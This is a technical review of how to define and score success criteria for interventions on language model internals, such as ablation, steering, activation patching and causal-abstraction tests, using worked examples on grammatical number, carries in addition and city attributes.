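# Defining success criteria for interventions on model internals

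## What it means to intervene on a feature, and why the result needs a standard

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside trained neural networks. Researchers look for parts of a network that match something a person can name, such as the language of a text or whether a noun is singular or plural. To check a match, they intervene on the part, which means changing it while the network is running, and observe the output. They define a success criterion before the experiment by specifying which behaviour would support the claim about the part and which would count against it.

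A language model given the unfinished sentence "The keys near the cabinet" should predict "are" as the next word, because the subject is "keys", even though the singular noun "cabinet" is closer to the verb. A researcher might find a feature inside the model and claim that it encodes that the subject is plural. If the researcher removes the feature and "are" is no longer the most probable next word, several quite different events inside the model could have produced that result, so it doesn't confirm the claim on its own.

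### Activations and features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers (a vector) for each one. In Pythia-70M, a small open model that Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, took apart in detail, the vocabulary holds 50,304 tokens and each vector has 512 numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, six in this model. Each layer has an attention part, made up of several "heads", which copies information from earlier token positions to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Both parts compute a new vector and add it to what is already there:

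r_new = r_old + attention output + MLP output

This running sum is called the residual stream, and each token position has its own. After the last layer, the model compares the sum at the last position with a vector for every token in the vocabulary. The resulting scores, called logits, determine the probability of each possible next token. The numbers the model computes along the way, at any layer and position, are called activations. They change with the input, whereas the model's weights are fixed after training.

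In the example, the information that the subject is plural starts at "keys" and has to reach "cabinet", the position from which the model predicts the verb. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) traced this path in the larger Pythia-1B with sentences such as "The keys to the cabinet". Ten neurons at the subject respond to plural nouns, one attention head carries most of the signal to the last position, and eight more neurons there raise or lower the scores of verb forms. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) describes a similar arrangement, in which features in early layers detect the subject's number and features in later layers promote verb forms. A claim like the researcher's can therefore be true.

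In the simplest account, a feature is a direction in the space of activations. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) starts from the hypotheses that networks represent concepts as directions and that they fit in more concepts than they have dimensions by using nearly perpendicular directions. If d is a direction of length 1 and h is an activation, the dot product h·d measures how far h extends along d. If the researcher's claim is right, h·d should be high at "keys" and low at "key".

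The directions do not come labelled, and researchers often look for them with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a separate model, which they train to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary:

f_i = ReLU(w_i·h + b_i)

ĥ = b + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + … + f_n d_n

Here f_i is the strength of feature i, d_i is its direction, and ReLU turns negative values into zero. Training penalises the squared distance between h and its copy ĥ. It also penalises the strengths, which keeps most of them at zero. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to about 34 million features on Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. The copies accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so they may miss up to 35% of it.

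That training objective does not include what the model does with a feature. One feature was active on text about the Golden Gate Bridge, and its label came from reading such text. For each feature, Templeton and colleagues therefore separate the claim that the concept is present when the feature is active from the claim that changing the feature produces relevant behaviour. Examples of text can support the first claim, but the second needs an intervention.

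### The basic edits

Ablation removes a feature. In its projection form, it replaces the part of the activation that lies along d with the corresponding part of a stand-in activation m:

h' = h − ((h − m)·d)d

Suppose the activation at "keys" had only two numbers, h = (5, 2), with m = (1, 3) and d = (1, 0). Then (h − m)·d = 4, and h' = (1, 2). The component along d now equals that of the stand-in, m, and the other number is unchanged. A common stand-in is the average activation over many texts, but the choice of stand-in can change the conclusion.

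Steering adds a multiple a of the direction:

h' = h + a·d

If d points towards "plural", a positive value of a pushes the activation towards "plural" and a negative value pushes it the opposite way. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) steered models along a direction that separates English from Chinese activations. In one small model, at a middle-to-late layer, this edit brought the share of Chinese characters in the output to 0.994, compared with 0.027 for a random direction of equal size.

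For an SAE feature, subtracting its own contribution gives h' = h − f_i d_i, which is steering with a = −f_i. This generally differs from projection, because other features in the dictionary overlap with d_i and projection also removes their contribution along d_i. Replacing h with the edited copy ĥ also removes everything the SAE failed to copy. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, recommend adding only the difference between the edited and unedited copies to the original h, so that an edit that changes nothing leaves h unchanged.

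Activation patching takes its replacement from another prompt. The researcher runs the model on "The key near the cabinet", saves the activation at "key", and then runs "The keys near the cabinet" with the saved activation in place of the one at "keys". To patch only the claimed feature, the researcher moves the component along d and leaves the rest:

h' = h + ((h_source − h)·d)d

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that ablation can disturb anything that depends on the activation, whereas patching carries over only what differs between the two prompts. Here, the prompts differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural.

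### What a changed output is compatible with

Three edits to the example might all cut the probability of "are" from 0.50 to 0.10. The invented numbers in this table show how the edits could still differ.

| | are | is | were | was | all other words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| Edit that changes number | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Edit that damages the model | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.73 |
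| Edit that changes tense | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.23 |

Only the edit to number fits the claim. The damaging edit spread probability over words that do not belong in the sentence. The edit to tense shifted the model to the past tense but left agreement intact, since "are" is still ten times as probable as "is". A researcher who recorded only the fall in "are" would score all three edits the same.

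How much a model's predictions worsen when a feature is removed is a poor guide to what that feature means. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked SAE features by this measure, selected five from the top 50, and patched them to try to switch the verb between "is" and "are". An edit succeeded if the verb switched when the patch came from a sentence with a different subject, but did not switch when only another noun differed. The success rate was 0% on three of the four models and about 64% on the fourth, Gemma-2-2B. In the three models where every edit failed, many of the features whose removal did the most damage were arbitrary fragments of one dominant direction in the activations. Excluding such fragments from the ranking raised the success rates only to 9.0%, 31.9% and 4.2%.

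Unrelated effects are harder to spot, because they can look like grammatical ones. Solinsky and Pakhomov could not rely on a single pair such as "is" and "are". The choice between those words also reflects whether the model is about to produce a progressive form ("is running"), so a feature for that could be mistaken for a feature for number. They therefore measured 367 pairs of verb forms together.

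### Change, match and route

For any intervention, it helps to ask whether the model's behaviour changed, whether the new behaviour is what the claim predicts, and whether the change came about through the mechanism the model normally uses.

Removing a component can hurt a model's performance on a task even if the component isn't specific to that task. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) selected the five attention heads in GPT-2 small whose removal most hurt a word-copying task. On fresh examples, removing them lowered the log probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for randomly chosen heads. But the heads also mattered for an unrelated arithmetic task, and in a larger rerun their effect on copying was no longer clearly distinguishable from that of random heads (p = 0.274). Huang therefore claims that the intervention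 had an effect, but not that the heads do something specific to copying.

An intervention can have the predicted effect without showing how the unedited model produces the same behavior. Solinsky and Pakhomov found a feature in Pythia-70M that consistently promoted plural verbs when they set it to a high value at the last token. But in unedited runs on sentences such as "The dogs that the cat sees", the feature followed the grammatical number of "cat", the nearer noun, and not of "dogs", the subject of the upcoming verb. So although the edit could produce the right verb, the model was not using that feature for long-distance agreement in these sentences.

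### The reference, and how to score against it

We can't judge whether a result matches a claim until someone has written down what the claim predicts. This standard, called the reference, is the behaviour a successful intervention should produce. In *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026), for instance, removing features that supposedly signal a grammatical error had to make ungrammatical sentences more probable, leave the probability of grammatical ones nearly unchanged, and affect the ungrammatical ones more.

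For "The keys near the cabinet", the obvious reference for patching is the model's own output on "The key near the cabinet". The reference for ablation is less clear. If the model represents singular and plural symmetrically, removing the number should leave "is" and "are" about equally likely. But Solinsky and Pakhomov found mostly plural features and hardly any singular ones, which suggests that singular is the default. If so, removing the plural feature should produce "is".

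Once there is a reference, normalised recovery gives the result as a fraction of the predicted change:

normalised recovery = (edited − unedited) / (reference − unedited)

The agreement gap, the natural logarithm of p("are")/p("is"), is a convenient quantity for calculating normalised recovery. In the table, the unedited gap is ln(0.50/0.05) = 2.30. Suppose the singular prompt has a gap of −2.30. The edit to number has a gap of ln(0.10/0.45) = −1.50, so its normalised recovery is (−1.50 − 2.30)/(−2.30 − 2.30) = 0.83. The edit to tense scores 0, as it should.

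The damaging edit scores 0.45, as if it had moved the model nearly halfway from plural to singular. In fact, its gap shrank to 0.22 because the model lost most of its ability to process the sentence. Heimersheim and Nanda warn of this weakness in measures based on the difference between two answers, and advise checking each answer separately. With a symmetrical reference, an edit that removes all grammatical information scores 0.5.

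Real scores also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. In the experiment by Yao and colleagues, the average gap was 3.48 on the original prompts and −3.48 on their counterparts. Patching a single direction in the output of the main attention head brought the gap on the original prompts to −1.50, a recovery of about 0.72. Patching the other 255 dimensions of that output moved it to 3.71, a recovery of −0.03. A negative recovery means that the edit moved behaviour away from the reference, in this case only slightly.

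A value above 1 means that the model's behaviour went past the reference. Solinsky and Pakhomov report 1.10 for one feature in Gemma-2-2B. Giving the feature its value from the singular sentence made the plural sentence look more singular, by their measure, than the singular sentence itself. Such overshoot is no better than a value of 1, and may come from an edit that is too strong or from leaving out components that normally hold the effect back. When the model barely distinguishes the two prompts before the edit, the denominator is close to zero and the score can take almost any value.

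The direction of the scale varies between papers. In *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024), a value of 1 means the patched model behaves like the unedited one.

### False passes and false fails

A false pass is a verdict of success when the claim about the feature is wrong. Lamsiyah and colleagues construct an example in which each activation has three numbers and the output is the sum of the last two. Prompt A gives the activation (2, 0, 1) and an output of 1, while prompt B gives (0, 0, 0) and an output of 0. The model ignores the first number and the second is normally inactive, so the third determines the output. Patching from A into B along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes B's activation to (1, 1, 0) and its output to 1. Normalised recovery is a perfect 1.0, even though the third number, on which the model relies, is still 0. The patch raised the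 output because it turned a difference in the first number, which the model ignores, into a change in the normally inactive second number.

A false fail happens when a correct claim fails its test. Redundancy is a common cause. When researchers disable an important attention head, other heads sometimes take over part of its work. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the replacements made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so the head appeared less than a third as important as it was.

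A standard can also be too strict. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) examines features for particular names, in sentences where the model must choose which of two people receives something. Removing one such feature reduced the correct name's logit advantage by 0.67 on average when the feature matched that name, and had essentially no effect otherwise. Even with fifteen of the features removed at once, the model answered correctly on 98% of prompts. These features would have met a standard that required a smaller logit advantage for the matching name and no change elsewhere, but a researcher who required wrong answers would have rejected all of them.

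## Turning a claim about a feature into a predicted behaviour

"This feature is for the name Mary" can mean that the model uses the feature when it outputs that name, or that it can't output the name without it. The name features in *From Correlation to Cause* fit only the weaker reading. Researchers therefore have to specify which reading they mean before they can predict what an edit should do.

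### Five kinds of claim

Most claims about features fall into five kinds. The table gives an example of each, using a feature F that supposedly represents a plural subject and the phrase "The keys near the cabinet".

| Claim | What it predicts | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary: the model needs F to choose "are" | Removing F ends the preference for "are" | "are" still wins clearly without F |
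| Sufficient: F is enough to bring about "are" | Giving F its plural value in a run on "The key near the cabinet" produces "are" | The verb stays singular |
| Carries a variable: F holds the subject's number | Swapping F between any two prompts changes the verb to fit the swapped number, and changes nothing else | The wrong verb for some pairs, or a change in tense or topic |
| Control: F is a means of making text plural | Adding F's direction makes plural verbs more common, in readable text and on new prompts | No effect at any strength, or an effect only in garbled text |
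| Erased: the edit removed the subject's number | Agreement is no better than guesswork, and no newly trained classifier can recover the number from the edited activations | A classifier or a new prompt brings the number back |

A feature can be sufficient without being necessary if the model can produce "are" another way, and redundancy can make a necessary feature look unnecessary. A test for erasure covers only the classifiers that researchers try, so a non-linear classifier may still detect grammatical number after an edit that prevents every linear classifier from detecting it.

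Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort evidence by Judea Pearl's "causal ladder". Correlations are on the lowest rung, the effects of interventions are on the middle one, and counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened in one particular case, are on the top one. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher rung. If a classifier can predict from a layer's activations whether a model will refuse a harmful request, the layer contains information about refusal, but the model may not use it. If replacing those activations changes how often the model refuses, the layer affects refusal on the tested prompts. Other layers might have the same effect, and the edit might fail on a new kind of jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round refusals).

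Patching experiments usually show that an edit is sufficient to change the output. Joshi and colleagues treat necessity as the counterfactual claim that, on this prompt, the output would have been different without this component. A researcher making this claim has to state what else stays fixed. This is easier for a network than for a patient, because the researcher can run the same prompt with and without the edit. But the researcher still has to decide whether the other components keep their original values or change in response to the edit, and the two choices can lead to opposite conclusions.

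If steering along a direction reliably makes a model polite, researchers can use that direction to control politeness. To claim that the model itself represents politeness along that direction, they also need evidence that the direction works on other kinds of text, has specific effects, and combines properly with the model's other computations.

Papers often blur these differences. Joshi and colleagues classified 186 claims from 50 papers and found that about half could be read as claiming more than their evidence supports. The classification depends on how readers usually interpret verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", so it measures loose wording rather than false findings.

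### Causal abstraction

The claim that a feature carries a variable is the most demanding, because it predicts an output for every pair of prompts. The theory of causal abstraction supplies those predictions. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2025) uses the theory as a common language for patching, ablation, steering and SAEs. The paper treats the network as a detailed causal system and works out when a much simpler system describes it correctly.

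The simpler system, the high-level causal model, has a few named variables and a rule for computing each one from the others. To intervene on a variable, a researcher replaces its rule with a fixed value and recomputes everything that depends on it.

The alignment specifies which part of the network stands for which variable, and how to translate activations into that variable's values. In an example from *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025), a small network compares four inputs. The variable "the first two inputs are equal" corresponds to a pair of hidden neurons, and it is true whenever both have the same activation. The alignment matters because, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out, two systems can agree under every corresponding intervention without that agreement determining where in the network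 each variable sits.

A variable in a language model may be spread over many neurons. Researchers therefore pass the activation h through an invertible function, often a rotation, and align the variable with some of the resulting coordinates, Π. They replace those coordinates and then apply the inverse function. When the function is a rotation and Π is a single coordinate, this is the patch along one direction d from the previous section.

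The test itself is the interchange intervention. A researcher chooses a base prompt b and a source prompt c, and makes matching edits to the two systems:

- H_{X←X(c)}(b) is the causal model's output on b when variable X has the value it takes on c.
- N_{Π←Π(c)}(b) is the network's output on b when the coordinates Π have the values they take on c.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of pairs in a dataset D for which the two outputs match:

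IIA = (1/|D|) Σ_{(b,c) in D} 1[ H_{X←X(c)}(b) = N_{Π←Π(c)}(b) ]

The bracket equals 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. To find a suitable alignment, researchers often use distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts a rotation by gradient descent until the network's outputs match the causal model's on training pairs. They then calculate IIA on pairs the search did not use.

### Swapping the carry

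*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the test with two-digit addition. Its causal model uses the addition method children learn at school. It computes a carry, which is 1 if the ones digits add up to ten or more and 0 otherwise, then adds the carry to the tens digits.

In the base problem, 17 + 25, the ones digits give 7 + 5 = 12, so the causal model writes 2 and carries 1. The tens digits give 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, so the answer is 42. In the source problem, 30 + 47, the ones digits give 7, so the carry is 0. With this carry in the base problem, the tens digits give 1 + 2 + 0 = 3, and the causal model answers 32. The network should also answer 32 when the carry feature's values are replaced with those from the source.

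The answer 32 is arithmetically wrong, which makes it a good test, because a damaged network is unlikely to produce it by accident. Other answers would suggest other accounts of the feature.

| Network's answer after the patch | What it suggests about the feature |
|---|---|
| 32 | It carries the carry |
| 42 | It makes no difference here |
| 72 | It carries the tens digit of the answer |
| 77 | It carries the whole answer |
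| Anything else | The edit did damage, or moved a mixture of things |

The choice of pairs matters as much as the formula. If the source is 28 + 36, its carry is also 1, so the causal model still outputs 42 and a feature with no effect would pass. If half the pairs in a dataset share a carry, such a feature would have an IIA of 50%.

The same method works wherever rules determine the outcome, including for a state with a known update rule, such as a board game position.

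### Changing one attribute and leaving the others

In the carry example, a single answer shows both whether the intended change occurred and whether anything else changed. For factual knowledge, researchers need separate questions to check these two things. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) provides a dataset for this purpose. It covers five types of entity, including 3,552 cities with six attributes each, such as country, continent and language.

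Suppose a researcher claims that a feature carries a city's continent. The base prompt is "Paris is in the continent of", and the source is a sentence such as "Tokyo is a large city". If the researcher patches the feature from the source into the base prompt, the model should answer "Asia". The source sentence does not ask about continents, so the patch is not just copying an answer that the model was about to give. If the researcher makes the same patch on "People in Paris speak", the model should still answer "French".

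Huang and colleagues score the two requirements separately and average them:

- Cause = the share of cases in which the patched attribute takes the source's value
- Iso = the share of cases in which the other attributes keep the base's value, averaged over those attributes
- Disentangle = ½ (Cause + Iso)

An average of the Cause and Iso scores near 0.5 is no evidence for the claim, because two kinds of useless edit also average about 0.5. An edit that does nothing has a Cause score of about 0 and an Iso score of 1, while an edit that turns Paris into Tokyo in every respect has a Cause score of 1 and an Iso score of about 0. The two separate scores are therefore more informative than their average.

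The Iso requirement can also penalise a correct patch. A city's country determines its continent. If a model works out the continent from the country, a patch that correctly changes France to Japan should also change Europe to Asia, and Iso would count that as a fault. Huang and colleagues accept that some attributes may be inseparable in a given model and treat such inseparability as a finding about the model. In their comparison on Llama2-7B, the most successful method was a version of DAS trained on both requirements at once.

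### MIB and its shared task

MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, applies such tests to several models and tasks so that researchers can compare methods. One of its two tracks covers circuits, which are sets of components and connections that supposedly perform a task. The other covers features that supposedly carry a variable.

In the circuit track, researchers patch everything outside the proposed circuit with activations from a counterfactual prompt. If the circuit is sufficient, the model should behave as before. They measure this with f, the logit difference between the correct answer and the counterfactual prompt's answer, normalised to be 0 when every component is patched and 1 for the unpatched model.

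Mueller and colleagues calculate f for circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and summarise the curve with two metrics. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under f, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between f and 1, and 0 is best. A circuit scores well on CPR if it contains the parts that help the model, but to score well on CMD it must reproduce the model's behaviour, so it also needs the parts that hold the model back.

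The best method overall estimated each connection's importance from gradients. On sentences in which the model must name the recipient of a gift, its circuits had a CMD between 0.01 and 0.04 on four models, compared with about 0.7 for random circuits. But a close match in behaviour does not guarantee that a method has found the right connections. Mueller and colleagues also tested the methods on a model they had trained to contain a known circuit. The same method scored 0.71 there at telling true connections from false ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A cruder related method, which had done much worse on CMD in most of the other tests, scored 0.78.

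The variable track uses IIA as the measure for most tasks. The table gives average results for Llama-3.1 8B in per cent, with the best layer in brackets. "Answer position" is a variable in multiple-choice questions that records whether the right option is first, second, third or fourth.

| What the researchers swapped | Answer position | City's continent | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions found by DAS | 77 (91) | 75 (83) | 54 (65) |
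| Selected neurons | 66 (73) | 68 (80) | 47 (58) |
| Selected SAE features | 58 (65) | 64 (72) | 38 (55) |
| The whole activation | 46 (68) | 53 (62) | 35 (45) |

DAS did best, as expected, because it optimises the score directly. More surprisingly, SAE features did no better than plain neurons. The last row is a baseline that swaps the whole activation. This changes everything at once, so a feature has to beat the baseline before anyone can say that the feature isolates a variable.

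The carry results are poor. In roughly a quarter of the pairs, the causal model's answer stays the same, so a feature with no effect would score about 25%. On Gemma-2-2B, DAS averaged 31%, which Mueller and colleagues describe as chance level. They suggest that these models may have no carry variable, or may store it in a form that linear methods miss. IIA alone can't show which is true. It also doesn't apply to the models' mistakes, because MIB leaves out prompts that a model answers wrongly.

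*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a competition based on MIB. Three teams submitted eight new methods to the circuit track. The most successful averaged several importance estimates, or dropped connections whose effect changed sign from one sample of data to another. The scores also show how much the choice of measure matters. One of MIB's own methods has a CPR of 3.20 on Gemma-2-2B, which is excellent by that measure, but it means that the method's circuits favoured the right answer about three times as strongly as the full model did, so they describe the model poorly.

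Only one team entered the variable track, with two methods that add non-linear steps to DAS. On Llama-3.1 8B, average accuracy for a city's country rose from 58% to 70%. The one method the team tried on the carry was no better than DAS (53% against 54%). Arad and colleagues caution that flexible methods may learn the variable themselves instead of finding it in the model, and they call for more controls.

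### Scoring a claim of control

No causal model specifies what a story about coffee should contain, so claims of control need a looser standard. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, propose two measures. The intervention success rate is the share of outputs in which strengthening a feature produces the intended content. The coherence-intervention tradeoff measures how much the text's grammar, consistency and relevance to the prompt decline as that rate rises.

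They chose ten simple topics, including coffee, chess and San Francisco, and 210 open-ended prompts that could plausibly lead to any of them. An edit succeeded if the topic's word or phrase appeared in the output. They plotted success against the relative size of the change to the activation, ‖h' − h‖/‖h‖, because edit strengths are not comparable between methods.

The most successful edits generally came from the logit lens and the tuned lens, which convert activations into scores for words in the vocabulary. They reached success rates of about 0.5 and 0.6 while coherence stayed close to normal. SAE features needed larger edits, partly because some labels were wrong. For example, a feature labelled "references to coffee" sometimes turned out to respond to beans. Asking the model to write about the topic gave a better combination of success and coherence than any edit.

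The lens result is weak evidence about what the model represents. A lens edit pushes the activation in a direction that raises the output score of the word the test looks for, so it is almost guaranteed to succeed. Bhalla and colleagues also found that SAE edits were almost perpendicular to lens edits, even when both succeeded. If unrelated directions can all make a model mention yoga, success with one of them does not show that it is the model's own yoga feature.

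### The flexible-alignment objection

Causal abstraction requires an invertible map between activations and variables but does not limit how complicated that map may be. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without such a limit, any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network that solves it. The proof assumes that the possible inputs are countable, no two inputs produce the same activations at any layer, every output is reachable from every layer, and the algorithm's steps fit the order of the network's layers.

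The result holds because the map can supply the algorithm's answer itself, so the network only has to output it. If every prompt produces a unique activation, that activation identifies the prompt. A sufficiently flexible map can then use the activations for b and c to look up the answer and return an activation that makes the network produce it.

This also happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues trained non-linear maps on the gift-recipient task, using an algorithm with one variable for the order in which the names appear. IIA reached 100% on Pythia models with random weights. They could also align the algorithm with small trained models that can't do the task.

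The usual reply is to allow only rotations or other linear maps. In the same experiments, linear maps came close to a perfect score only on the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly as the model's own ability did. But this restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues recommend it only where there is reason to believe that. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task.

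Linearity doesn't rule out spurious features either. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model with an extra neuron that is −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman" and has no outgoing connections. Another direction in the same layer controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A patch from "The woman next to the counter" into "The man next to the counter", along a direction halfway between the two, works like the false pass in the previous section. It turns a difference in the unused neuron into a change along the direction that controls the verb, and if the change is large enough, the verb switches from "is" to "are". Judged by IIA, the model would seem to choose between singular and plural verbs by the subject's gender, which it never does. In real models, DAS with linear maps found such "parasite features" for agreement and two-digit addition.

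A better safeguard is to test whether the alignment correctly predicts the effects of new edits on new inputs, which a lookup table can't do. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the IIA of their non-linear map collapsed. A random split of the prompts had not revealed the problem because the same names appeared in both sets. RAVEL has a setting that holds out whole entities, and MIB's private test set for the gift-recipient task contains names that are absent from the public data. Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that the question of which maps to allow is best studied in connection with generalisation and prediction.

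### The choice of variables

Even a perfect test requires someone to choose the variables. The 2026 post *Your Causal Variables Are Irreducibly Subjective* argues that this choice comes before causal inference, which can neither make nor validate it. For example, the result of testing whether an attention head makes a model truthful depends on what counts as truthful. Similarly, "helpfulness" and "helpfulness that creates no liability for the company" are different variables, and testing the same feature against each could give different results.

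A reader asked whether unsupervised learning, in which an algorithm finds the variables, would remove the subjectivity. The author replied that it only moves the subjectivity into the choice of data representation and algorithm, since people still judge the results by whether they look right. To address the subjectivity, the post recommends defining each variable in plain language, having a language model apply the definition, checking samples by hand, and publishing the labelling procedure with the code.

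The objection is strongest for concepts such as truthfulness, because people agree on what a carry is and that "keys" is plural. Researchers also choose which variable to test, but that choice doesn't determine the result. Mueller and colleagues chose the carry, and the models mostly did not behave as predicted. Such a failure is evidence only against the chosen variable, in the places and forms that the researchers searched. A model that estimates the rough size of a sum and works out its last digit separately could add correctly and still fail every test for a carry.

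## Choosing what replaces a removed feature

A researcher who claims that a model needs a feature has to show how the model behaves without it. Later layers take a full vector as input, so the researcher has to replace the feature with something, and different replacements can lead to opposite conclusions about whether the model needs it.

Suppose the activation at "keys" extends 5 units along the direction thought to represent "plural", and the activation at "key" extends 1 unit. The table shows what each of the four main methods would replace the 5 with.

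| Method | Replacement value | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zero | 0 |
| Mean ablation | The average over a reference dataset | 3 if half the nouns in the dataset are plural, 2 if a quarter are |
| Resample ablation | The value from another, randomly chosen prompt | 1 or 5 |
| Optimal ablation | The constant that disturbs the model's outputs least | Whatever an optimiser finds |

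None of these values necessarily represents "number unknown". Zero lies beyond the singular value, so zero ablation could make later layers process the noun as more singular than "key". If resampling supplies another 5, the feature's value stays the same.

### What each value deletes

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), which examines attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into two parts:

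output = μ + δ(x)

Here μ is the average output over a reference dataset, and δ(x) is the difference from that average on prompt x. Zero ablation deletes both parts, while mean ablation deletes only δ(x). If a head adds the same vector on every prompt, zero ablation can do damage, but mean ablation has no effect.

Under zero ablation, "absent" means that the component contributes nothing. *Thinking Sparks!* therefore treats a large effect only as evidence that the model needs the heads under complete removal. Even that evidence is imperfect, because zero has no special meaning for most components. The model may never have produced an exact zero in training, so some of the damage may come from giving later layers an unfamiliar input. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, makes an exception for SAE features, whose default value is zero.

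Where the zero is applied also matters. An attention block in GPT-2 computes each head's output separately, then mixes them all before adding the result to the residual stream. Huang found existing code that set a head-sized slice to zero after the mixing, which removes a small part of every head's output. Across GPT-2 small's 144 heads, the effects measured this way were almost uncorrelated with those measured by correctly zeroing each head before the mixing (r = 0.057), and the two methods shared none of their top five heads.

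Under mean ablation, "absent" means the component no longer distinguishes one prompt from another. The information that remains depends on the dataset. If every prompt calls for a name, the average can still signal that a name comes next. The average can also be a value the component never takes. In Mueller's example, the joint activations of two neurons lie on a circle, so their average is the centre, which no input produces.

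Resample ablation replaces a feature's value with one from a run on a different prompt. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports the argument for this method, that zeros and averages take the model too far from activations it could have. But a resampled value also brings in information about the other prompt, and the result varies with the prompt used.

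A 2026 experiment on Gemma-2-2B shows that zero and mean ablation can give sharply different results. The experimenter had found an SAE feature that was active on repeated words and phrases, and wanted to know which attention head in the same layer made it activate.

| Head removed | Change in the feature, zero ablation | Change in the feature, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
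| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 2 | about 0% | +14% |

Under zero ablation, head 3 stood out. Under mean ablation, head 2 had the largest effect, in the opposite direction, and removing head 3 didn't weaken the feature. The experimenter dropped a half-written report that head 3 drives the feature. However, the averages came from the test prompts, which all contained a repetition, so head 3's average output may still have signalled a repetition. Averaging over prompts with and without repetitions would be a fairer test. The experimenter studied only one layer of one model and did not try resampling.

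The choice of replacement doesn't always change a study's conclusions. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, used zero ablation to compare circuits for six tasks in five models. With one method of finding circuits of heads and MLPs, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. They concluded that such circuits are not specific to their tasks, and their conclusions held when they repeated the experiments with mean ablation.

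### Corrupting a clean run or restoring a corrupted one

When the replacement comes from a chosen prompt, researchers can patch in either direction. For example, the clean prompt might be "The keys near the cabinet" and the corrupted prompt "The key near the cabinet". Noising puts a corrupted activation into the clean run. If the model no longer favours "are" over "is", that activation was necessary to maintain the behaviour. Denoising puts a clean activation into the corrupted run. If the model then favours "are", that activation was sufficient to restore the behaviour.

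Noising and denoising results don't imply each other. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the two words together. Noising shows that both the head and the neuron are necessary. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because the neuron's clean activation already includes the effect of the head's output. Restoring a late component can therefore bring back a behaviour that depends on many earlier components.

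For a circuit, the researcher must also decide whether to edit the circuit or everything outside it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) set out the four combinations in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*.

| Starting run | Edit | Expected result if the circuit is right |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Corrupt the circuit | The behaviour disappears |
| Clean | Corrupt everything else | The behaviour remains |
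| Corrupted | Restore the circuit | The behaviour returns |
| Corrupted | Restore everything else | The behaviour stays absent |

A researcher can test whether a circuit is sufficient by restoring it in a corrupted run or by corrupting all the other connections in a clean run. The second test is stricter because it confines the clean signal to the circuit. In the first, the signal can also spread through connections outside the circuit.

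### How far the method moves the score

Miller and colleagues retested three published circuits. One performs the gift-recipient task in GPT-2 small, another completes documentation for Python functions in a tiny transformer, and the third retrieves an athlete's sport. The researchers varied the replacement value, the token positions they edited, and whether they ablated whole components or only the connections between them.

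Miller and colleagues give most detail on the gift-recipient circuit. Its faithfulness score is the right name's logit advantage over the wrong one when only the circuit is intact, as a percentage of the full model's advantage. The circuit's discoverers had reported 87% after mean-ablating the heads outside it, although they had described the circuit as a set of connections. When Miller and colleagues ablated the connections outside it instead, the median score rose well above 100%, so the circuit alone favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model did. Scores were lower with resampling than with mean ablation, and they were also lower when ablation covered every token position.

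The score also depended on the order of the calculation. The 87% came from averaging the logit advantages first and then taking the percentage. Taking a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gave a substantially higher score. Scores on individual prompts varied enormously, and a few reached tens of thousands of per cent, so a good average can hide a circuit that is far too strong on some prompts and too weak on others.

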